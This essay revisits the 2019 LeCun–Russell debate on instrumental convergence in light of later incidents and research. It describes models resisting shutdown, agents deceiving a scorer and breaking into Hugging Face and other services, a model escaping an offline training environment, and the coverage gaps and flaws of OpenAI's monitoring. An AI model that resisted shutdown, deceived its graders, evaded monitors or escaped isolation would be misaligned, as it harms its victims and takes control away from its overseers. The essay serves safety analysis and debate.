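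The explanation that models resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear fits LeCun's view better. If adding a sentence about priorities stops the resistance, the problem looks like a missing safeguard that a competent designer can add. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a clear rule about which flaw they were allowed to use, and they expected to fail if they broke it, so they tried to deceive the scorer that they thought would enforce it. They treated the safeguard as an obstacle, like the robot that jams its off switch because it is penalized only for hurting the human.

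A reader of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that the resistance came from a habit learned in training. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding them for correct answers to tasks that a program can check. The reader suspected that the models keep acting as if they will be secretly graded. To test this, the reader rewrote Palisade's instructions so that a model would earn points for allowing an announced shutdown and none for the maths. Under these instructions, warning the model that it would never run again did not noticeably increase resistance. The reader concluded that the habit of completing tasks explained more of the resistance than a survival instinct did.

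The Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with a scorer that did not work as they imagined fits this explanation well, though they had also read about such a check in the paper on ExploitGym. Neither side in 2019 described this cause exactly. Russell imagined a machine that calculates how to maximise its reward, but a habit could produce the same behaviour without any calculation about survival. LeCun expected designers to choose the objective, but here they rewarded correct answers and may have produced a tendency to finish tasks strong enough to compete with their instructions. Another reader doubted that the distinction would last, because resisting shutdown to finish the current task might be a short-sighted version of self-preservation, which more capable systems would extend to future tasks.

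Imitation of human text most plausibly explains behaviour that serves no obvious task, such as blackmail without an assigned goal and the protection of other models. Neither side in the thread foresaw this cause.

These causes can combine. The evidence is strongest for task-driven behaviour, because it comes from both real incidents and staged tests, and because removing the conflict with the task ended the resistance.

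### Could a system trained in advance still deviate?

LeCun described AI systems as trained in advance and so unable to deviate. His point about training still applies, because developers train today's agents largely in advance and an agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works.

But what agents learn is now general enough for them to make new plans. On the message board that METR studied, at least two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes, and others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, the agents adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. Nobody had given them instructions for such a community. The group's conventions could change from day to day without any change to the agents' networks, because the agents built on each other's messages.

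LeCun could reply that the agents were still doing what training had taught them, such as persisting with hard problems and writing software. That may be true, but a system that does only what it has learned can still disobey its instructions. For Russell's argument, it is enough that a trained system can work out a new way to reach its goal, even if it learns nothing more.

### How to tell the causes apart

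Researchers could distinguish the causes by taking one shutdown test and changing a single feature at a time. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce resistance | Change that should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Means to the task | Another system will finish the task just as well | Wording that recalls stories about rogue AI |
| Imitation of human text | Plain technical wording with no hint of death or rebellion | Whether shutdown would interrupt the task |
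| Trained-in habit | Training a copy with rewards for stopping when asked | Telling the model that another system will finish the task |
| Unclear instruction | Saying which instruction comes first | A threat to delete the model |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda have already tried both changes in the last row and got the results we would expect if unclear instructions had caused the resistance. As a useful next step, BlueDot proposes starting from Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clarified instructions and testing whether resistance returns under greater pressure, or when the shutdown looks like a system fault. The instructions would have to stay just as clear, or a lack of clarity could again explain any resistance.

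The habit is harder to test because outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model. A developer could compare copies of one model from before and after its training on checkable tasks, and give some of the later copies extra training that rewards stopping. If resistance appeared only after the task training and faded with the extra training, even in unfamiliar settings, a learned habit would be the likely cause. METR has called for broadly similar investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to find out what motives led to serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers doing the work.

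A further test would make shutdown useful for the task. For example, a model might need to switch itself off to free memory for another program to finish the job. A model that values survival only as a means should accept this and might even propose it, while one that values survival for its own sake should hesitate. The agents that gave up their own runs in July 2026 were in a situation close to this, but many of them had little to lose by stopping. A proper test would use models that were still doing well and place the choice within ordinary work, so that they had no reason to treat it as a puzzle.

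## Are bad objectives noticed and corrected in time?

LeCun's argument relied on people to notice a machine's mistakes and change its objective before much harm was done. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* he called for objectives that people could change "quickly when issues surface", and gave Facebook as his example.

LeCun wrote that Facebook had given up clicks as its objective and, about two years earlier, had also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. It had also limited clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over material from publishers. He called the story "unremarkable" because, he said, people correct bad side effects when they emerge. Russell took the same change as proof of his own point and ended with "QED". He argued that Facebook's platform was super-powerful because it connects with billions of people for hours every day, and yet the company had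 put the wrong objective into it.

Neither of them asked whether the new objective was better, though researchers inside Facebook had been warning for about a year that it was not.

### What Facebook changed in 2018

The warnings became public when Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described internal documents that the Wall Street Journal had obtained. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had announced a new goal for the News Feed, the personalised list of posts that users scroll through. Product managers, who had been trying to help people find relevant content, would now try to increase "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Zuckerberg said that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The documents show that the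 company was also motivated by fear that people might eventually stop using the platform, since comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017.

Facebook used points to measure how "meaningful" the interactions on a post were. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to how the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a holiday photo with 200 likes would have scored 200, while a post with ten likes and 20 long, furious comments would have scored 610. The angry emoji also earned five points, and Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that it dominated many pages after the change.

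The formula worked by its own measure. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful. But Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties had learned to provoke outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative.

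| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Zuckerberg announces the new goal |
| Summer 2018 | In repeated surveys, many users say their feeds have got worse |
| Autumn 2018 | BuzzFeed's chief executive complains to Facebook that divisive posts spread furthest |
| April 2019 | A Facebook data scientist proposes limiting reshares that reach people with no link to the original poster |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook stops boosting posts for their predicted reshares and comments as strongly, but only on civic and health topics |
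| August 2021 | Facebook says it is expanding tests of a similar change for political posts |

The first partial correction therefore took about two years, and Facebook was still testing a broader one after three and a half years. In April 2020 a team leader proposed extending the civic and health fix to other posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the faulty measure that the fix was meant to correct.

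These documents are limited as evidence because they are a leaked selection and BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the old formula. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a good reply to people who blame Facebook for political division in general, but it does not address the finding that the formula rewarded anger.

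LeCun was right that people could change the objective, and no software tried to stop them. But "unremarkable" is too generous a word for a repair that introduced a new fault that the company tolerated because fixing it might have reduced engagement. Russell was right that capable people put bad objectives into powerful systems, and Facebook had done it at least twice. But his "QED" goes too far, because the ranking program, unlike the coffee robot, did nothing to protect its objective. The resistance came from managers who valued what the objective produced, which fits Mallah's warning about the pressure to make money better than it fits instrumental convergence.

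### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI corrected a bad objective much faster in 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

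LeCun had wanted designers to be able to add new terms to an objective, but in this case adding a term probably helped cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

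Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they have half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer moves ahead once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though nobody has removed the safeguard or decided to reward flattery.

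OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and launched it. The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The user trial was a particularly poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of data had just become part of the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would also do well in the trial.

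This is still one of the better cases for LeCun. The company noticed the fault within days, withdrew the update, and added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Unlike Facebook, it had a conspicuous fault to correct and an old version that was ready to use and easy to restore. Restoring the old model could not undo any rash decisions people had made on the updated model's advice, but it stopped the model from encouraging more.

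### The pauses of 2026

The failures of 2026 were more serious, and companies responded by stopping some of their own work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* reports that in July OpenAI took a misbehaving internal model offline while it built new safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month also entered four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company then immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let such jobs resume only after reviewing them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for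 longer.

OpenAI had replaced the live internet in training with an "offline world" of saved web pages, but on 20 September a model escaped from this as well, through an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused its frontier training again, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), and resumed on 1 October.

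OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the planned release of the model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, existed by the time OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

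All this counts in LeCun's favour. Companies in fierce competition stopped valuable work, at what OpenAI called "great cost", and no model prevented them. But the order of events favours Russell. The August pause came after agents had broken into real companies, and OpenAI admits in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The September escape came about a month after the company described its stronger isolation. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November California sued the company. The state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement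 with four firms*.

Some of the year's failures had little to do with bad objectives. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a security test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, so the model treated the real site as part of the exercise and broke into it. LeCun could fairly call this an ordinary engineering mistake, since a correct network setting would have prevented it whatever the model's objective.

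But many of the repairs were also to restrictions on what the models could reach, whereas LeCun had expected people to control machines mainly by changing their objectives. OpenAI has worked on objectives too, for example by improving the models that assign rewards, but it writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore depends heavily on such restrictions.

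The pauses also depended on the companies' willingness to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some work that summer without the pledge. But a company that stops only when it is well ahead is least likely to stop when the race is closest, which is when Mallah would expect the most pressure to cut corners.

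### Can AI police AI?

OpenAI is now counting on something like LeCun's last safeguard, a specialised machine that would "win every time" against a rogue one. In *Pacing model development*, it writes that it expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models".

Its monitoring system uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine what the model did and whatever reasoning is available to them. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the responsible staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. LeCun had allowed his defender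 as much computing power as its opponent, so a monitor that worked with this amount would need less than he allowed.

OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of its most capable hacking models attack them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the results. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. However, OpenAI found no route to the internet that the agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so the monitoring held up better than the isolation. This is OpenAI's account of its own system, and "trivially" does not rule out routes that take more effort.

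Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI told them it had fixed these in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. If a monitor caught 99 percent of the serious misbehaviour in eligible traffic, and misbehaviour were spread evenly across all traffic, it would catch about 93 percent of the total at the higher estimate and 74 percent at the lower one. It would catch less if agents knew which traffic was not monitored. OpenAI was expanding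 the system during the review, so its coverage has probably improved since.

How well a monitor works also depends on the model it watches. *Managing frontier AI risk* notes that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. A chess program needs no such help from its opponent, which is another reason to doubt that LeCun's rule about specialised machines applies here. His comparison with the police is more realistic. Police forces often arrive after the crime and don't catch every criminal, but they make crime rarer, and that is good enough when society can survive the crimes they miss.

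OpenAI can now stop a model quickly once someone decides to, but noticing a problem takes longer. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. Every research job needs Control Room's permission to keep generating output, and the system can cut a job off within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all the jobs stop. Under the targets OpenAI published in August, an alert may come up to 30 minutes after the monitors detect something, and staff may then take another 30 minutes to decide what it means. Because Control Room works by refusing requests sent through OpenAI's own systems, it would have no effect on a copy of a model running on someone else's computers.

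### Failures that nobody can repair

Facebook could change its formula because it still controlled the feed, and OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because it still controlled the servers. In each case people noticed the fault, had the power and time to correct it, and eventually wanted to. Russell feared a failure in which the machine takes away that power. A list of successful corrections, however long, contains no examples of that failure, and nobody would survive to record the worst case, human extinction.

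A record of successful repairs is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose people have repaired 100 out of 100 serious failures. Even if the failures were independent and equally dangerous, that record would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance of up to about 3 percent that the next one will be irreversible. At 3 percent each, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one of the next 25 failures would be irreversible. The next failures will also involve more capable systems, so the chance for each could be higher than 3 percent.

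None of this shows that an irreversible failure is likely. LeCun could answer that the same argument applies to any new technology, and that engineers learn to prevent large failures by studying small ones, as they did with aircraft. But after each crash, there were still other aircraft, and investigators could examine the wreckage. The comparison holds only if AI failures also stay small enough to study.

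More useful evidence would show how close a system could come to escaping control permanently. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside the participating companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity. Staff can still recover from a rogue deployment if they can find it and switch it off, so it is important to measure how well one could withstand a determined effort to remove it. Outside experts could test this by repeatedly helping capable models try to set up a lasting rogue deployment in a safe replica of a company's systems. If the defenders always shut it down, that would support LeCun, especially if they still did so as the models improved. Attempts that lasted longer with each generation of models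 would support Russell.

It would also help to know who discovers real failures, and when. A fault that a company's monitors catch before it affects anyone outside the company is better evidence of control than one a victim reports.

Some of this work has begun. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters most, because without it the absence of observed attempts is weak evidence that there were none. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but complained that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief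 executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

OpenAI also wants a written *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration. It says it is hard to make these arguments as rigorous as the ones already used in other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability. Evidence that people could control the last model is therefore only a partial guide to whether they can control the next one.

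## How the exchange has been cited and what its participants said next

When the thread reached LessWrong in 2019, several readers thought the real dispute was whether people would notice AI's failures and fix them in time. A moderator curated Pace's copy, the site's way of recommending a post to everyone, because it looked like a real conversation and brought in outside views. Other readers were less impressed, and one thought that the two sides had mostly talked past each other and that Pace exaggerated by calling comments under a Facebook link an "actual debate". Pace replied that he had meant the phrase partly as praise. He agreed that it was a bare-minimum debate, but he had never seen these people have the conversation before.

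One reader praised Bengio's moderating and thought Russell's early "zingers" could easily have derailed the discussion. Another pointed out that Russell was more hopeful than many people on LessWrong. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Russell had called himself an optimist, though he thought researchers had barely begun to address the problem of controlling AI.

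LeCun also posted Pace's copy on Facebook, where people began a second discussion. A LessWrong reader pointed out an exchange there between Zador and Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Pace did not add that exchange to his copy.

### What readers thought the two sides disagreed about

One reader recognised a pattern from earlier arguments about AI. Somebody warns that AI might destroy humanity without the right safeguards, and a sceptic asks why anyone would build it without them. Both agree that AI needs safeguards, but the sceptic expects AI to be like other technologies, where accidents happen and engineers learn to prevent them as a normal part of development. The sceptic also thinks engineers can't learn much until the technology exists.

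Another reader compared the two sides to specialists who underestimate each other's work, like a newspaper's accountant who thinks of writing articles as "just journalism" while its journalists think of the accounts as "just accounting". Russell was in effect saying that you can't just add safeguards, and LeCun that you can't just build an autonomous superintelligence. If everybody thinks their own job is hard, hearing safety researchers say so about theirs does not help an outsider tell a real crisis from a false alarm. Someone replied that the cause could run the other way, since people who find AI safety trivial don't go to work on it. They thought that both effects probably occurred, but that this one explained more. In either case, outsiders should pay more attention to the researchers' reasons than to how many of them are worried.

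One reader offered a different explanation, that LeCun and Russell disagree about how science advances. In this account, LeCun tinkers, trying what looks feasible, fixing problems as they arise and looking for a theory afterwards, while Russell wants a theory he trusts before he starts. LeCun had defended tinkering in an earlier argument with the AI researcher Ali Rahimi, complaining that an attitude like Rahimi's had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. Another reader thought this record was a good reason to trust LeCun's instincts about making AI more capable, but feared that people would also trust them about making it safe. LeCun's failed experiments with neural networks did little harm, but tinkering is a much worse method if one failure could be irreversible.

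Some readers thought developers would learn to build safeguards whether or not they worried about humanity. One argued that an AI that doesn't yet understand the world needs safeguards to stop it from destroying itself, so its developers would have some experience with them before it became dangerous, unless its abilities grew very suddenly. Others replied that safeguards for the machine need not protect anyone else, since a robot can learn not to jump from a great height without learning to care about the people below.

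One of these replies also weakens LeCun's 2015 claim to the BBC that there was no reason to build robots with a drive for self-preservation. The reader described a robot that keeps destroying itself. Its makers give each replacement its predecessor's memory and a negative reward for the previous robot's destruction, until the robot learns to stay intact. Anyone who owns an expensive robot has a commercial reason to do something like this. The habit would help a robot avoid falling down stairs, but it might also lead the robot to resist being switched off.

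One reader thought LeCun's comparison with laws suited Russell's position better. Liberal societies try to maintain conditions in which people with different ideas of a good life can all pursue them, rather than agreeing on one set of values and maximising it. That is more like a machine that is unsure what people want and leaves room for several possibilities than one with a fixed objective and some penalties.

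### Turner's verdict

About a year later, LessWrong held a retrospective on the best posts of 2019. Bensinger nominated Pace's copy of the debate, though he did not think the discussion was great on its own. He suggested that it might help people understand why the field did not agree on safety, and might help newcomers get oriented in the field by showing them the views of leading researchers.

Turner accepted the first reason and rejected the second. He considered the debate historically important but "really, really confused", and said he would never use it to introduce anyone to the subject. He thought it had not changed many minds and lacked the philosophical insight he expected from the site's best essays. Pace couldn't imagine it going into the book of selected posts either.

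Turner had also annotated the entire conversation, mostly to check whether each claim followed from the one before it. He later added a note that the annotations seemed to be gone. He thinks he kept them under a university account that he could no longer use after 2022.

Turner's main complaint was that nobody had identified the right question. He thought the participants should have chosen a task environment to represent the real world and stated their beliefs about what objective the machine might have. They could then have debated how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that a machine would learn to seek it. He wrote that he had wished his own work on this were months further along.

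He is a little unfair to Zador, whose remark about "a set of measure 0" was a claim about this probability. Zador meant that killing all humans would be the best strategy in almost no scenarios. But he didn't say which scenarios he was counting or how much weight each deserved. If he had, he and Russell could have compared their assumptions.

But answering Turner's question would not have settled the dispute with LeCun, which was about the objectives that competent designers would choose. Turner's formal work was also hard to follow for at least one reader, who wrote that instrumental convergence was a very simple idea that they understood very well, but that they could not understand the paper after hours of trying. Turner said at the time that he would wait for his results to pass peer review before sending them to LeCun and the others.

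### What later writers used it for

The GreaterWrong version of *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* lists about 40 posts and comments that link to it, the last from January 2023. The list counts some cross-posted articles twice. It covers only LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, so it reflects one community's interest.

Much of that interest was in how sceptical experts think. The list includes posts in which people ask why AI researchers put the probability of doom so low, and which reasonable, prominent people are confident that AI won't kill everyone. In the retrospective, a reader who valued the thread summarised the sceptics' view as the belief that alignment will be easy, and that controlling AI will be easy enough to cover any gaps. The thread led this reader to expect most of the danger to come from subtle faults, because people would notice obvious ones.

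In 2022, after LeCun published a design for autonomous machines, another reader used the thread to interpret it. In this reader's opinion, LeCun thought in terms of safeguards that would let people recover when a machine behaved badly, rather than an objective that captured what people value. The design seemed to explain why, since a complete specification of human values would look close to impossible for a machine like that.

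Turner and his colleagues cited the thread in their paper on power-seeking, and Carlier and Davidson linked to it in their essay on what economists know about agents. One researcher returned to the Facebook thread to link his own paper in support of Bengio's last comment. The paper classifies ways that several optimising systems can fail when they interact, such as by failing to coordinate or trying to feed one another false information. He admitted that its argument was not airtight, but thought it gave firmer grounds than Bengio had for expecting such interactions to be hard to control.

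Turner's review is the clearest case of someone using the thread as an example of poor debate. Other writers have treated the thread or the op-ed as a statement of the sceptical position to answer or improve. Boudry and Friederich cite the op-ed this way.

### A better version of LeCun's argument

*Fetch The Coffee!* is the most careful attempt to improve LeCun's defence, which it found unconvincing as he had given it but thought could be developed. The designers of the general-purpose servant in the essay would have given it an objective like fulfilling requests, rather than fetching coffee, and it would work out what "fetch the coffee" meant when somebody said it. It could hardly do this without some uncertainty about the answer, and Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about their objectives.

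The essay adds that a machine that behaves correctly except when it comes to killing seems more complicated than one that behaves correctly without exception. If training tends to produce the simpler machine, designers might get some safeguards without having to build them in.

A reader answered that this misplaces the danger, which lies in the servant's actual goal of fulfilling requests. The servant fetches coffee impeccably, and will even explain its plan beforehand, because fulfilling the request involves both. But the reader pictured it in the basement, engineering a new race of beings that constantly make easily satisfied requests. Years of well-behaved coffee deliveries would be no evidence against this, since coffee was never the servant's goal.

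The reply works only if the servant wants to fulfil as many requests as possible, because a servant that simply acts on the requests it receives has no reason to create more. So the two disagree about whether training would produce a machine that maximises something without limit. LeCun thought only a stupid designer would write an open-ended objective, but a machine might acquire one through training without anyone writing it.

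The essay's author concluded that if the argument depends on such fine points about language and competence, people who share Russell's views would be wise not to call it trivial or their opponents stupid.

### How many experts know the argument?

LeCun is an unusual sceptic because he spent years arguing about instrumental convergence. In Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of the term. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of them must have had other reasons or known the idea by another name.

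Field found that the experts fell into two groups, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people cannot control. LeCun would fit at the head of the first group and Russell at the head of the second. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

The survey can't show that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. LeCun and Zador encountered the argument directly from one of its best-known advocates and were not persuaded. A better test would be to explain Russell's coffee robot to a random half of a group of sceptical experts, explain something unrelated to the rest, and compare their opinions before and after.

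### A second copy of the thread

The French newsletter Parlons Futur published its own selection of the Facebook comments, *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*. It includes some remarks missing from Pace's copy. In one of these, a commenter, Chris Rose, asked what advantage superintelligence would give anyone in a fistfight. LeCun answered that physics limits intelligence. Heat limits how much computing power fits into a given volume, and energy and the speed of light limit how fast the parts can communicate. A smarter machine would therefore have to be larger and use more power, he argued, which would make it easier to attack.

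These limits apply to computation per unit of volume, not to total computation, so LeCun's conclusion follows only for a machine whose parts must all stay close together.

Another commenter, Emilio Frangella, doubted that people could predict the behaviour of something far more intelligent than all of humanity. LeCun replied that a virus can't predict a person's behaviour either, but can still kill them. His example also illustrates Russell's point, because a virus kills people without hating them or wanting to rule them.

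The newsletter left out Rossi and Mallah. Russell was answering Rossi when he quoted the question of why anyone would build machines that don't share human values, but in the newsletter he appears to be answering LeCun's remark about brakes. Also missing is one of the more perceptive remarks in the thread, given Facebook's later history: Mallah's warning that people have strong motives to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

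### LeCun's machine with built-in guardrails

After 2019 LeCun worked out in more detail how a machine could carry its own safeguards. He calls the approach *objective-driven AI*. In slides for a talk in July 2023, LeCun (2023) describes a machine that plans in four steps:

1. It forms an estimate of the present state of the world.
2. It considers a sequence of actions and uses a *world model*, a learned simulator, to predict the state that each action would lead to.
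3. It scores the predicted states. A task cost measures how far the final state falls short of the goal, and guardrail costs penalise unsafe states anywhere along the way.
4. It searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the predicted states, the machine looks for the actions that minimise

*C*(*s*ₙ) + *G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ)

where *C* is the task cost and *G* the guardrail cost. LeCun notes that this is the same as model predictive control, an established method in engineering.

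Suppose a robot can carry coffee down a corridor in 10 seconds, passing very close to a person twice, or take a clear route in 16 seconds. It chooses the route with fewer penalty points, where each second adds 1 point and a guardrail adds 5 for each close pass. The corridor totals 20 points and the clear route 16, so the robot takes the clear route. If the guardrail applied only to the final state, the robot would take the corridor, with 10 points against 16, because both routes end in the same place. It would also take the corridor if each close pass added only 2 points, for a total of 14, so someone has to set the guardrail's penalty high enough.

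This design improves on what LeCun proposed in the thread. A machine that consults its objective every time it acts can change its behaviour as soon as somebody changes a guardrail, without retraining. That would make it much easier to update objectives when problems emerge, as LeCun wanted to do.

LeCun's plan for objective-driven AI also removes one of his defences. In 2019 he told Russell that AI systems did not use their objectives while they worked, and that nobody knew how to build an autonomous machine that could find new strategies in the real world. Objective-driven AI is a plan for building that machine. If the machine's world model includes its off switch, it will predict that being switched off would stop it delivering the coffee, and the task cost will favour plans that keep it running. Only the guardrails would prevent this, so they have to rule out tactics a designer may not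 think of, such as jamming signals or locking doors.

The guardrails also depend on the quality of the predictions. LeCun recognises that the world is not fully predictable, and his design includes extra variables that stand for information the machine lacks. The machine can vary their values to generate different possible futures, but it can easily miss rare dangers this way. If a child runs into the corridor in one of every 100 plausible futures, a machine that samples 20 of them will miss the child 82 percent of the time, and one that samples 300 will still do so about 5 percent of the time.

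### Agents that cannot foresee what they will do

In January 2026 LeCun criticised the AI agents that companies were selling, saying he could not imagine building such agents unless they could predict the consequences of their actions (Fortune, 2026). In April he told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks". He said that today's systems manipulate language well enough to fool people into thinking they are smart, but are helpless in the physical world (Brown University, 2026).

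LeCun describes an agent that does harm because it does not predict the consequences of its actions, while Russell's coffee robot predicts them accurately and does harm because nothing in its objective counts against the harm. A good world model would help with LeCun's problem but make Russell's worse, since a machine that predicts consequences accurately can also predict who is about to switch it off.

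The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seem to have had some of both faults. They planned well enough to break into a real company, but spent days trying to trick their way past a check that did not exist.

LeCun had left Meta, Facebook's parent company, by then. He told Fortune that he left partly because Meta had chosen to concentrate on language models, and that his doubts about them had made him unpopular there. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* adds that Meta had drawn his research lab into short-term work, and that there was talk of restricting what the lab published. He co-founded a company, AMI Labs, and seven months after leaving Meta he was still telling audiences that language models were a detour, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He now has a commercial interest in that opinion, although he also held it at Meta while the company was investing in language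 models.

### Bengio's machine without goals

In 2019 Bengio thought that dangerous machines were not imminent, but he later changed his mind about how urgent the danger was. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he dates the change to ChatGPT, which made him realise that AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected.

Bengio's account of where the danger comes from has also changed. The participants in the thread mostly discussed objectives that designers write down. In a later talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that reinforcement learning gives a system goals that nobody specified, including habits in how it interprets the explicit goals in its instructions. It picks up more implicit goals when it learns to imitate people. He argues that an AI needs both the ability and the intention to do serious harm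 on purpose. Tests can track the ability, but he expects it to keep growing, so in the long run people will have to control the intentions.

Bengio proposes a remedy called *Scientist AI*, which he is developing at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into three parts: intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and *affordances*, meaning what a system can do in the world. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. One component of the system generates ideas, and a neutral estimator checks them. According to Fortune (2026), the system would give truthful answers based on probabilities and would not try to please or persuade anyone.

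If somebody asked this machine whether the coffee robot could deliver more coffee by disabling the human, it should answer yes without acting on that answer. It would understand instrumental convergence without being subject to it. The design applies the op-ed's claim that intelligence does not supply a goal. Zador and LeCun thought this separation of intelligence from goals was a reason not to worry, whereas Bengio thinks engineers will have to work hard to achieve it.

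A machine that only predicts can still affect the world through its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If training rewarded a system simply for forecasts that came true, it could learn to prefer self-fulfilling ones, and that preference is a kind of goal. The estimator therefore has to be both accurate and indifferent to what its answers cause. A person who wants power could also ask a perfectly honest machine for a plan and carry it out, so Bengio's worry in the thread about a single greedy human applies to his own invention.

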